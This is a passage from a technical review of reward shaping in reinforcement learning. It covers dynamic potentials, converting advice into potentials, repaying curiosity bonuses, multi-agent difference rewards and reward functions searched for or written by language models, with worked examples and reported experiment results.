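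Bahrpeyma calls shaping dynamic only if the rule for the extra reward changes after learning begins. A potential that rises with each completed step of a plan doesn't count, because it is a fixed function of a state that includes the current step.

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that an agent can settle on a policy before its potentials have settled, as long as each extra reward uses the right potentials. Some researchers had believed this was impossible.

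### Which potential to subtract

Their rule is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. When the agent leaves a state, it loses the potential the state had when the agent arrived, even if that potential has since changed.

Suppose state A has a potential of 0 and state B a potential of 10, with γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B gives an extra reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. While the agent is in B, A's potential rises to 4. Moving back gives 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −6.4, which is discounted to −5.76 because it comes one step later. The two extra rewards add up to 3.24. This equals 0.81 × 4 − 0, so it depends only on the first and last potentials. The agent's next step out of A subtracts A's potential of 4, which is discounted to 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and cancels that total.

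Now suppose B's potential falls to 2 while the agent is there, and the program subtracts the new value. Moving back then gives 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, or 1.44 after discounting, and the sum is 10.44. The agent keeps the additional 7.2. If B's potential rose before every visit and fell during it, the agent could keep gaining extra reward by going round the loop forever, as it could with a flat bonus for entering B.

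The proof is the same cancellation as for fixed potentials. Along any path, the potential that a state had on the agent's arrival appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and with the same discount. Only the first potential is left:

return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀, t₀)

That potential was set before the agent made its first choice, so no policy can affect it. The same argument applies from any later moment. For an agent that arrived in state s at time t, shaping lowers the optimal Q-value of every action by Φ(s, t), so the best action stays the same.

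With several agents, each can have its own potentials, which change on their own schedule. The argument for fixed potentials still applies. Shaping lowers agent i's return by Φᵢ(s₀, t₀) whichever policy it chooses, so the Nash equilibria don't change.

### Potentials that never settle

Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with random potentials that kept changing until the end of training. In their first experiment, a Q-learning agent had to solve a maze whose best route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 on every step and received 100 at the goal. An episode ended after 1,000 steps if the agent hadn't reached the goal.

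One group of agents learned without shaping. In a second group, every state the agent entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a third, the potential was a random number between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which tended to reward the agent for moving away from the goal. Exploration fell from ε = 0.4 to zero over the first 500 of 1,000 episodes, and each version ran 100 times.

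All three groups learned the 41-step route, although both shaped groups took longer. Uniformly random potentials between 0 and 50 have an average of 25 in every state. The experiment used γ = 1, so the average extra reward for a step was 25 − 25 = 0. The shaping therefore added noise that slowed the agents down but didn't favour any route. The potentials that pointed away from the goal did less damage than the uniformly random ones because parts of the best route lead away from the goal.

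The maze didn't fully meet the condition that terminal states have a potential of 0. In the version based on distance, the goal had a potential of 0 because its distance from itself is 0. Devlin and Kudenko don't describe setting the goal's potential to 0 in the version with potentials between 0 and 50, so those agents would have finished with a leftover potential of 25 on average. This can't have changed the best route, because with γ = 1 the average leftover was the same for every route and for episodes that ran out of time.

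The second experiment used nearly the same two-agent game in which a poor fixed potential had made agents play safe. Matching in the risky state again earned a reward of 10 and mismatching −10, but the safe state gave only 5. Each agent had its own random potentials. In one version, they ranged from 0 to 50 for every state. In the other, they ranged from 35 to 50 for the state that follows a mismatch and from 0 to 15 for all other states. The extra rewards were often larger than the game's own rewards.

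Without shaping, the agents learned the best joint policy in less than 10% of 100 runs. They learned it more often with either kind of random potential. In every run where they didn't learn it, they ended up playing safe. No pair settled on mismatching, which isn't an equilibrium, even when the potentials favoured it.

The random rewards probably helped by keeping the agents in the risky state longer. At first, neither agent can predict the other, so they match about half the time and average 0 there, less than the safe reward of 5. The risky state is better only once they match more than 75% of the time, and an agent without extra rewards usually stops choosing it before then. Extra rewards of up to 50 keep disturbing the first agent's estimates, so it returns to the risky state often enough for the pair to learn to match.

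Agents that stop exploring too early do poorly in the game, so almost anything that keeps them exploring might help, including reducing ε more slowly. In the maze, where ordinary exploration was enough, the same kind of noise only delayed learning, so the game result is not an argument for random shaping in general.

### Why starting values can't do the same job

For an agent that stores its value estimates in a table, adding a fixed potential has the same effect as choosing different starting values. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this equivalence does not hold when the potential changes during learning.

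Suppose an agent in state S can go left to X or right to Y. S has a potential of 0, and X and Y each have a potential of 4. One agent starts with a table of zeros and receives shaping rewards. Another receives no shaping rewards, but its starting values equal the potentials. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, going right once raises the value of that action in S to 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8 for both agents.

X's potential then rises to 14, and both agents try left. The shaped agent's entry for left rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 14 = 6.3. The other agent's entry rises only to 1.8, because its table still contains the old potential. The shaped agent now prefers left, while the other has no preference.

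Someone could choose starting values that had the same effect only if they knew the change in advance. Resetting the table after each change would erase what the agent had learned. The difference in behaviour is temporary for a single agent that meets the conditions of the convergence theorem, but it can be permanent with several agents because their early choices affect which equilibrium they reach.

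### Where the guarantee stops

According to Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review, the theorem requires changing potentials to stay within fixed bounds in a task that never ends, as it does for potentials that don't change. With γ = 0.9, potentials that grew by 12% per step would break this condition, since 0.9 × 1.12 is slightly more than 1. In a task that ends, the theorem also requires terminal states to have a potential of 0. A program that learns its own potentials won't necessarily meet this requirement, so the designer has to impose it.

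Changing potentials can also cause problems for the many neural-network agents that save past steps and train on them again later. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. The program can instead recalculate both with the current potentials. Each round of training then uses ordinary fixed shaping, which doesn't change which policies are best, but every revision of the potentials gives the network a new set of values to learn. The theorem doesn't show that learning remains stable when this happens.

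A potential can also depend on the learner, for instance on its current Q-values or policy. Bahrpeyma argues that the guarantee then applies only to a much larger problem, whose state includes the learner's own internal values, and doesn't carry over to the original task.

Learning can go wrong when the potential depends on the agent's current preferences. Suppose an agent chooses between left, which is worth 3, and right, which is worth 1, and either choice ends the episode. The starting state has a potential of 10 when the agent prefers left and 0 when it prefers right. At any one moment the potential lowers the rewards for both choices equally, but the agent's table combines experience from different moments. While the agent prefers left, the reward for left is 3 − 10 = −7, so the table entry for left soon drops below the entry for right. While the agent prefers right, it receives 1 for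 right and 3 when it occasionally explores left. The entry for left therefore rises until the agent prefers left again, and the reward for left returns to −7. The agent can keep switching for a long time, although left is always better. The random potentials in the maze didn't cause this problem because they didn't depend on the agent's preferences.

### Turning advice into potentials

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to rate states. Someone might want to reward every move to the right without knowing what potentials would have that effect. If they give moving right a potential of 1 everywhere, a move right followed by another earns an extra reward of 1 − 1 = 0 (ignoring discounting), so the advice is lost.

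In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any reward into changing potentials. The adviser writes a reward function R†, such as 1 for every move right or down. Alongside its Q-values, the agent learns a second set of values Φ(s, a), which predict the return from −R†, the advice with its sign reversed. The current estimates serve as the potentials:

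F = γΦ(s′, a′, t′) − Φ(s, a, t)

Reversing the sign makes the extra rewards match the advice. If the advice gives a reward of 1 on every step forever and γ = 0.9, Φ settles at −10. The extra reward is then 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 1, as intended.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. When they gave the advice as a plain bonus, the agent got worse as training continued. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it can earn about 50 by stepping right and left forever, but only about 32 by walking the 38 steps to the goal. When they converted the advice into potentials, the agent learned significantly faster than without advice.

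Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried a cart-pole task with a limit of 10,000 steps, where the advice was to push the cart towards the side on which the pole was leaning. Towards the end of training, agents with converted advice kept the pole up for 9,982 steps on average, compared with 9,511 for agents with a plain bonus and 5,115 for agents without advice. The plain bonus did so well because the aim is to keep going, so a loop does no harm. They tuned the discount factor separately for each method, but their method also came first when all the methods used the same discount factor.

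The method's proof had an error. A potential that depends on the action lowers each action's Q-value by a different amount, so the agent has to add that amount back before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated the amount as the value of Φ at the start of training, which makes a correction seem unnecessary if Φ starts at 0 everywhere.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this holds only for the first action the agent ever takes. From any later time t, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s, a, t), so the agent has to add the current value of Φ, which is usually no longer 0.

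However, once Φ has settled, the extra rewards equal the advice on average, so the agent maximises the task reward plus the advice. Bad advice can then change the best policy just as a plain bonus can. The agent on the large grid may have avoided the loop only because its training stopped after 100 episodes, before Φ had settled.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the error on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents that used the original method didn't learn the best policy, even with more exploration, while agents that added the current value of Φ did. But when the advice pointed towards the goal, agents with this correction learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

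The slowdown occurs because Φ keeps falling for recommended actions during training. Suppose Φ was −1 when a recommended action earned its extra reward, which raised the action's Q-value by 1. If Φ has since fallen to −3, the agent adds −3 to that Q-value, leaving it 2 lower than it would have been without advice.

Their repair, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only and learns Φ separately. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

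Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice has no influence. On the small grid, agents with PIES found the best policy even when the advice was bad. Good advice helped them learn faster there, and the speedup was clearer on the large grid and in the cart-pole task.

However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the fading period to suit the advice. On the small grid, it was 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who knew which advice was bad would ignore it. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the similar criticism that, under a fixed schedule, an agent may spend too much training on bad advice and too little on good advice.

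### Fading a bonus to zero

A simpler approach is to add a plain bonus to the reward and gradually reduce it to zero. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a language model that directs teams of agents, did this. Once the bonus is gone, the agent learns from the task reward alone, and its Q-values will eventually become correct if it keeps trying every action in every state.

The agent may have stopped exploring by the time the bonus fades. A plain bonus becomes part of the Q-values, which stay distorted until new experience corrects them. With PIES, the Q-values never contain the advice. In the earlier example with a loop between A and B, looping is the best policy for any flat bonus above about 4.2. If the bonus falls steadily from 9 to 0 over 1,000 episodes, looping remains the best policy for about the first 530. An agent that explores very little after that may never discover that the goal is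 now better.

Several agents also risk getting stuck in a poor equilibrium of the original game after the bonus that led them there disappears.

A designer can also fade potential-based shaping, but the weight then has to be part of the potential. Bahrpeyma gives the safe form as

F = γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s)

where w and w′ are the weights at the times when the agent arrived in s and s′. Multiplying the whole extra reward by the latest weight is unsafe. If the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 while the agent is in B, with its potential of 10, the agent gains 9 on entering and loses only 4.5 on returning to A. The error is tiny if the weight falls slowly. It disappears altogether if the weight changes only between episodes and terminal states have a potential of 0, because the potentials are then fixed within each episode.

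### Paying back curiosity bonuses

A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for reaching states that it has rarely visited or can't yet predict. Such bonuses usually fade as the agent learns, but they can distract it from its task. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, cite an agent that became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images, which it could never learn to predict.

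One solution is to give the bonuses as usual and subtract their total discounted value on the last step of the episode. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 0.9, and the agent receives bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two. Their value discounted to the start is 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. Subtracting 1.45/0.81, or about 1.79, from the reward on the last step cancels them. This is potential-based shaping in which the potential before the last step is minus the value of the bonuses still to come, although nobody has to calculate it.

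Because the bonuses add up to zero whatever the agent does, they can't change which policy is best. The proof requires that no bonus depend on actions the agent takes later. The bonuses still guide the agent early in training, because they cancel out so late that the agent takes a long time to learn that they add nothing to its total reward.

Taking back all the bonuses at the end of an episode makes the last states look bad, and these are often the closest to the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which first subtracts the average bonus from every bonus, so that the amount taken back at the end is zero on average.

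They tested both versions on DoorKey, a small grid where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The only task reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and an episode can last up to 640 steps. The bonus was a constant divided by the number of times the agent had visited the current state in that episode. The table shows the settings with the smallest and largest constants, which also used different discount factors. Episode lengths are averages at the end of training.

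| Bonus | Small, γ = 0.99: training steps | Small: episode length | Large, γ = 0.995: training steps | Large: episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Did not learn | 634.8 |
| Plain | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Did not learn | 634.7 |
| Repaid, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

With the large bonus, the second version learned almost five times as fast as the plain version and found shorter routes. With the small bonus, the plain version learned slightly faster. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easier tasks an agent can learn that pursuing the bonuses is futile and start ignoring them before it has solved the task.

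Another experiment tested a large curiosity bonus on a cliff-walking task, where agents don't need exploration bonuses. Agents with the plain bonus never learned to reach the goal. Agents with the corrected bonus did as well as those without a bonus, which supports the claim that the correction prevents harm. On a cliff 50 squares long, no group learned a reliable route in the time allowed.

Cancelling bonuses with later penalties is harder in long episodes because of discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of 640 steps requires a penalty of about 615 on the last. Later work by the same group, including *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), extends the guarantee to a wider class of bonuses. One method that Bahrpeyma describes can cancel each bonus at any point after the agent receives it, as long as no bonus remains uncancelled at the end of the episode.

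ADOPS, the method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), does not need to subtract bonuses later. The agent estimates its future task reward and its future bonuses separately, and the program adjusts a bonus only if that bonus would change which action is best. Suppose going to the goal is worth 20, while exploring a side room is worth 15 plus a bonus of 9. The bonus would make the side room the better choice, so ADOPS cuts it to just under 5. It would leave a bonus of 3 unchanged.

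In Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which MuZero scored 0, ADOPS did better than plain curiosity bonuses and the earlier corrections. But its adjustments are only as good as the agent's own estimates, which are poor early in training. Bahrpeyma adds that the proof assumes training ends in a stable policy.

Lidayan and colleagues take a more general approach in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024). Their potential depends on the agent's whole history, and so on what it has had the chance to learn, rather than only on where it is. According to Bahrpeyma's summary, if this potential is bounded and never falls during training, the policy that is best with shaping eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible task return. This guarantee is weaker than exact preservation, and it allows the bonus to mislead the agent in the meantime. For example, the potential could be the number of different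 rooms the agent has ever visited. In a building with twenty rooms, it can rise only twenty times, after which the agent has nothing more to gain from it.

### Combining potentials with difference rewards

A difference reward helps an agent distinguish its own contribution to the team, but it includes no guidance about the task. A potential can provide that guidance, but someone has to write it. Devlin and colleagues combined them in two ways.

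The first, counterfactual as potential (CaP), needs no advice from the designer. Each agent receives the team's score plus a shaping reward, and its potential is the score the team would have had without it:

Φᵢ(s) = W(s₋ᵢ)

This potential changes when the other agents move, even if agent i stays where it is. The theorem for changing potentials therefore applies, and CaP keeps the equilibria of the team's score.

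The second combination, difference rewards incorporating potential-based reward shaping (DRiP), adds a potential written by the designer to the difference reward:

Dᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Devlin and colleagues tested both on the crowded beach. In the single-step version, agents with DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than agents with the difference reward alone. But the potential in that test guided each agent to a particular section, in an arrangement already close to the best one. A potential that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final score. Even then, agents with DRiP did as well as agents that learned from the team's score plus the most helpful of four potentials.

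CaP did significantly better than the team's score alone. It did worse than the team's score combined with the detailed potential in the single-step version, but better than that combination in a version with five steps, although it used no advice.

In a second task, four agents started near the centre of a grid and had to observe four points near the corners, one of them worth five times as much as each of the others. The designer's potential was the agent's distance from the centre. On a 100 × 100 grid where 5% of moves failed, the difference reward alone did worse than rewarding each agent for its own observations. Adding the potential to the difference reward raised the team's score by 196% and gave the best result of all the methods. This is better evidence for DRiP than the beach task, because the potential contained no information about where the valuable points were.

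Using both methods at once usually did worse than using the difference reward alone. Devlin and colleagues explain that CaP's potential contains the same information as the difference reward, so combining them adds noise without adding any knowledge.

DRiP keeps the equilibria of the difference reward, which in a single-step game are also the equilibria of the team's score. In longer tasks the two sets can differ, because an agent's earlier moves may change what the others do later, and therefore change the amount that the difference reward subtracts. Devlin and colleagues therefore recommend CaP to designers who need a guarantee that the equilibria of the team's score are kept, and DRiP to those who care more about performance.

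## Can useful rewards be learned or written by machines?

People designed most of the extra rewards described so far by guessing what would help. A computer can search for useful rewards instead. It trains an agent with a candidate reward, measures the trained agent's performance using only the task reward, then changes the candidate and tries again. The training is the inner loop, and the search for a better reward is the outer loop.

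Write φ for the numbers that define the extra reward and θ for the agent's policy. The two loops solve these problems:

- Inner loop: find θ\*(φ), the policy with the highest return from the task reward plus the extra reward φ.
- Outer loop: choose φ to maximise J(θ\*(φ)), where J is the return from the task reward alone.

The extra reward doesn't count towards J. If an agent trained with a bonus for riding a bicycle towards the goal learns to ride in circles, it never arrives, so J is low and the outer loop drops the bonus. Designers who choose rewards by trial and error act as the outer loop themselves.

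### An old question about food and water

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) compares the outer loop to evolution. Only reproductive success counts in evolution, but animals also find food, play and exploration rewarding. The paper defines the optimal reward for an agent as the one that leads to the highest average fitness over a set of environments, where fitness is whatever score the designer cares about.

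They tested this on the game of food and water that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants. Fitness was the number of steps without hunger. Singh and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 3,240 different reward functions, for lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and found that this one worked best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

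Thirst has no direct effect on fitness, but a hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward per step if it is also thirsty. Drinking therefore improves its reward immediately, long before it gets back to the food. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on hunger alone included a penalty of this kind. The useful range was narrow, and some of the other reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agents rarely ate. One of Booth's participants had made that mistake by giving 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The search settled on −0.01 for the same situation, so a hungry agent keeps losing reward if it stays at the water.

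In a second game, food was hidden in boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat the food at once, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when a box was half open, so agents learned to open boxes before they held any food. Once food appeared, these agents collected it at a nearly constant rate, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open boxes to get food.

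A reward that differs from the fitness score helps a Q-learning agent because the agent's lifetime is limited. With unlimited time, the agent could learn the best policy from the fitness score. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes such rewards as a way to make up for limited computing resources. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, which fits Booth's finding that a reward tuned for one algorithm can work badly with another.

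The search took a lot of computation for a reward with only four numbers. Simulating one lifetime for each of the 3,240 candidates takes 243 million steps. Singh and colleagues averaged over repeated lifetimes for several combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, and kept the best result for each candidate. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for reward functions that improve learning.

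### Following the slope

The outer loop needs fewer trials if it can calculate which way to change the reward. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), Hu and colleagues start from an extra reward f that a designer has already written, which may be good or bad. The agent learns from

r + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

and the outer loop adjusts the weight z for each state and action so that the resulting policy earns more task reward.

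A simplified example shows one step. Suppose an agent goes right with probability p and left otherwise. Going right earns a task reward of 1 and going left earns 0, but the designer has mistakenly added a reward of 2 for going left, with a weight of z. The return with the extra reward is p + 2z(1 − p), so it changes by 1 − 2z for each unit of p. Starting from p = 0.5 and z = 1, an inner step of size 0.1 gives

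p′ = 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 2z) = 0.4

The task return equals p′, so it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. By the same formula, each unit of z lowers p′ by 0.2, so an outer step of size 1 reduces z from 1 to 0.8. As the two steps alternate, the agent gets slightly worse until z falls below 0.5 and then improves. If z can become negative, the bad advice turns into a useful penalty for going left.

The agents that learned to reward each other in Escape Room used the same kind of calculation, with the giver's own payoff as the outer score. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) credits Hu's method with using helpful rewards and limiting harmful ones, but calls for more research on its performance and range.

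The calculation fails when the agent most needs help. In the chain of twenty states, an agent that never reaches the end has a task return of 0 whatever the weights are, so the outer loop has no gradient to follow. Looking only one step ahead also undervalues a reward whose benefit comes much later. The agent must also learn while its reward changes, and Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how the speed of these changes relates to the stability of learning.

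### Thirty agents with their own rewards

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used evolution as the outer loop for a team game. DeepMind's agents played Capture the Flag two against two in a version of the video game Quake III Arena, and the team that captured more flags in five minutes won. Each player took about 4,500 actions per game and saw only its own view of the map. Agents rewarded only for the result of the game learned nothing.

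The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as capturing a flag. Each of the 30 agents had its own table of internal rewards, one for each kind of event. In the inner loop, the agents learned to maximise these rewards. In the outer loop, the training program regularly compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning. The weaker agent copied the stronger agent's network, internal rewards and learning settings, and the program then changed some of the copied numbers at random by 20%. The weaker agent then played at least 1,000 games before the next change.

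The reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large but shrank as the agents improved. Over the same period, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag both doubled. Training lasted 450,000 games, or about four years of play.

By the end, the agents were far better than strong human players. Two of them captured 16 more flags per game, on average, than two humans did. Agents that learned from the game's standard points while playing against themselves stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players.

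This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved rewards, because the stronger agents also had more varied opponents, automatically tuned learning settings and a network that worked on two timescales. Jaderberg and colleagues tested versions without some of these parts and found that the full combination did best. The failure of the agents rewarded only for winning is easier to interpret, since it shows that self-play needed some kind of intermediate reward. Jaderberg and colleagues also warn that their outer loop is greedy, because it selects whatever wins now.

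### Language models that write reward code

Evolution could change only the sizes of the 13 rewards, which were for events that the game already counted. A language model can also decide what to count. In Eureka (2023), GPT-4 was given a task description and the source code of a simulated environment, and it wrote reward functions as computer programs. After agents had trained with these rewards, GPT-4 received statistics on each part of the reward and revised the code. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 robotics tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

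Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, adapted the idea to cooperating agents. Two cooks in the game Overcooked share a kitchen and receive 20 points for each soup they deliver in 200 steps. The loop works as follows:

1. A language model writes four reward programs, each of which gives a separate extra reward to each cook.
2. The system rejects or repairs programs that crash, act at random or produce unbounded rewards.
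3. New agents train from scratch with each program, using the algorithm MAPPO for 21 iterations.
4. The system ranks the programs by points from soups alone.
5. The model receives these scores and three further measurements: how unequally the extra rewards fall on the two cooks, whether they rise and fall together, and how strongly the cooks' actions depend on each other. It then writes four new programs.

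The table shows the average points per episode for the task reward alone and for the best program of each round.

| Kitchen | Task reward alone | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains were largest where agents given only the task reward rarely delivered anything. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, and one has to pass ingredients to the other. The extra rewards there were divided more evenly in the second round, so both cooks had something to learn from.

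Overcooked already has simple hand-written rewards for intermediate steps, but Urgun and Gungor compared their programs only with the task reward. Their result therefore shows that extra rewards helped, but not that a language model was needed to write them. The table also reports the best of four programs in each round, which favours lucky training runs, and the reported spread measures variation across test episodes rather than across repeated training runs.

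### One reward for many kitchens

*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) reported a stronger test in October. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote one reward program for a family of related tasks, using three of them for development. Urgun then froze the program and used it to train new agents on two tasks that the model had not seen during the search. He compared the program with each game's built-in intermediate rewards. In Overcooked, these are 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for fetching a dish when one is needed and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

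The model could read the game's code, inspect recordings and write its own analysis programs. In one kitchen, it found that the second pot had stayed empty through eight recorded episodes. It wrote a reward that accounted for demand and partly shared credit for production, and deliveries rose from nine to twelve per episode.

Agents trained with the model's first draft of the reward won only 22 of 256 games in a battle of five soldiers against six. The model then examined missed chances to fire, removed the penalties for individual deaths and revised several other terms. Agents trained with the new version won 238 games.

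In the two unseen kitchens, the frozen program earned 58.2% and 52.5% more than the built-in rewards. For the battles, Urgun also tested two simpler ways of using the language model, one that gave it a fixed set of training statistics and one that imitated Eureka. The first two columns of results are win rates in the unseen battles, averaged over ten training runs.

| Source of the reward | 10 soldiers against 11 | 10 random units a side | Calls to the model | Input tokens |
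|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | 27.3% | 74.6% | none | none |
| Eureka-style | 87.6% | 70.8% | 18 | 3.3 million |
| Fixed statistics | 91.2% | 77.1% | 18 | 3.5 million |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 155 | 15.0 million |

This is good evidence that a reward written by a machine can work beyond the tasks used to develop it, although one of the battles treated as unseen had appeared in pilot runs. The ranking of the three language-model methods is less certain, because Urgun ran each search only once and GARDEN made far more calls to the model. In Overcooked, the built-in rewards normally fade during training, but Urgun kept them constant to match the generated ones, which may have weakened the baseline.

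The search for each family took up to 33 training runs of about five million steps each, or about 165 million in all, on one graphics processor. Reusing the program spreads this computation over later tasks. But every run used MAPPO, so the results don't show whether the program would help a different algorithm, and Booth's experiments suggest it might not.

### Turning rankings into potentials

GARDEN's generated rewards don't have to take the potential-based form, so they can change which joint policy is best. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's judgements within that form. During training, a model that can interpret images compares the camera views of two robots to judge which is contributing more to the team, or whether they are contributing equally. It compares each pair in both orders, because such models can favour whichever image comes first.

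The method turns these judgements into a score cᵢ for each robot with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors. It assumes that robot i wins a comparison with robot j with probability

e^(cᵢ) / (e^(cᵢ) + e^(cⱼ))

and finds the scores that best explain the observed results. A further formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and each robot's share is its potential. If robot A wins three of four comparisons with robot B, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If both shares were 0.5 one step earlier and γ is 0.99, A gets an extra reward of 0.99 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.24, while B gets 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

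These potentials change during training, so Wang and colleagues rely on the guarantee for changing potentials to keep the game's equilibria the same even when the model's judgments are wrong. They also set the potential of terminal states to 0, as the guarantee requires. Because the shares always add to 1, they show which agents are contributing more but don't rise when the whole team makes progress.

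Wang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks in which robots sometimes run out of power and drop out for a while. The robots received 1 for finishing the task and −1 for a collision or running out of time. After 50 million steps, success rates were:

| Task | Robots | MAPPO alone | With MARS-RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through a doorway | 2 | 2% | 52% |
| Herd sheep | 3 | 6% | 68% |
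| Collect balls | 4 | 3% | 46% |

Having the same model score each robot directly worked less well on these tasks and made training unstable, although in Overcooked it did about as well as the rankings. Training took up to 30 hours instead of 16. The number of comparisons also grows roughly with the square of the team's size, from 2 for two robots to 90 for ten.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right about 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that with more comparisons, the scores approach the model's own consistent preferences. Repetition therefore removes random errors but can't correct a bias that affects every judgement. They also show that the scores would match Shapley values if the model judged by Shapley values, but stress that this is only a way to interpret the scores.

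Wang and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy against a detailed hand-written reward that came with their tasks. They did not report how well robots learned from that reward directly, so the experiments don't show whether the model's judgements are a good substitute for it. The robots don't need the judge after training. In a real building, two robots trained in a simulation with a smaller judge passed through a doorway without colliding in 16 of 25 attempts.

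### A negative result

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) argues that agents can't overcome coordination problems by each learning their own extra rewards. In the experiment, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In one group, each agent had a small network that produced an extra reward from its local observations. Akella compared this group with ordinary independent learners and with MAPPO, which trains with a central critic.

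| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| Independent learners | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Independent learners with learned shaping | −24.20 | 0.89 |

The large gap between MAPPO and the other two groups is little evidence about learned shaping, because no group combined learned shaping with a central critic. The relevant comparison is between the two groups of independent learners, whose scores did not differ significantly. With only three training runs per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

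MAPPO's score of 1.92 is also hard to explain, because the task reward subtracts distances and collision penalties and so can never be above zero. The score must include something else, probably the hand-written bonuses Akella added for covering and approaching landmarks. MAPPO also covered the fewest landmarks. Akella attributes this to strategic positioning, but a difference in how the groups were scored would explain it more simply.

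The method didn't fully test the two-level scheme either. Akella describes updating the policy and the reward network together, with no outer loop that judges the extra reward by the task score alone. The Capture the Flag agents had such a loop. Each learned from its own internal rewards, without a central critic, and they coordinated well enough to beat strong human teams. This shows that individually learned rewards can support teamwork, though not that agents can coordinate without any central component, because the outer loop compared and copied agents centrally. Akella's experiment supports only the much narrower conclusion that one way of learning rewards brought no measurable benefit in one small task.

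### Is reward engineering ending?

Su and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that hand-written rewards for several agents are becoming obsolete because people will state goals in ordinary language and language models will turn them into rewards. They expect three benefits: a phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" conveys more than a weighted sum, a model can revise the reward when agents misbehave, and people can read and check a goal written in words.

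When Su and colleagues published the paper in January 2026, they had little evidence from teams of agents. Eureka's results came mostly from single agents, and the five experiments they propose had not been run. They acknowledge that models can write unsafe rewards, that "agents should cooperate" can mean many things, and that existing demonstrations involve about two to ten agents. They expect that, in the near term, engineers will refine rewards drafted by models.

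GARDEN has since provided some of the missing evidence. The program for kitchens worked in unseen kitchens, and a separate program for battles worked in unseen battles. This supports the claim that people need not rewrite intermediate rewards for every new setting. But Urgun's outer loop chose the programs by counting soups and victories, both scores that people had defined.

A mistake in the outer score would do much more harm than a mistake in a candidate reward. If the outer score had the same loophole as the first bicycle reward, the outer loop would favour rewards that taught the agent to ride in circles.

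The two-level scheme still makes the designer's work easier, because the designer no longer has to find a reward that is both correct and easy to learn from. The outer score only has to rank trained agents correctly, so it can be rare, slow or computationally demanding, as long as some candidates do well enough to stand out.

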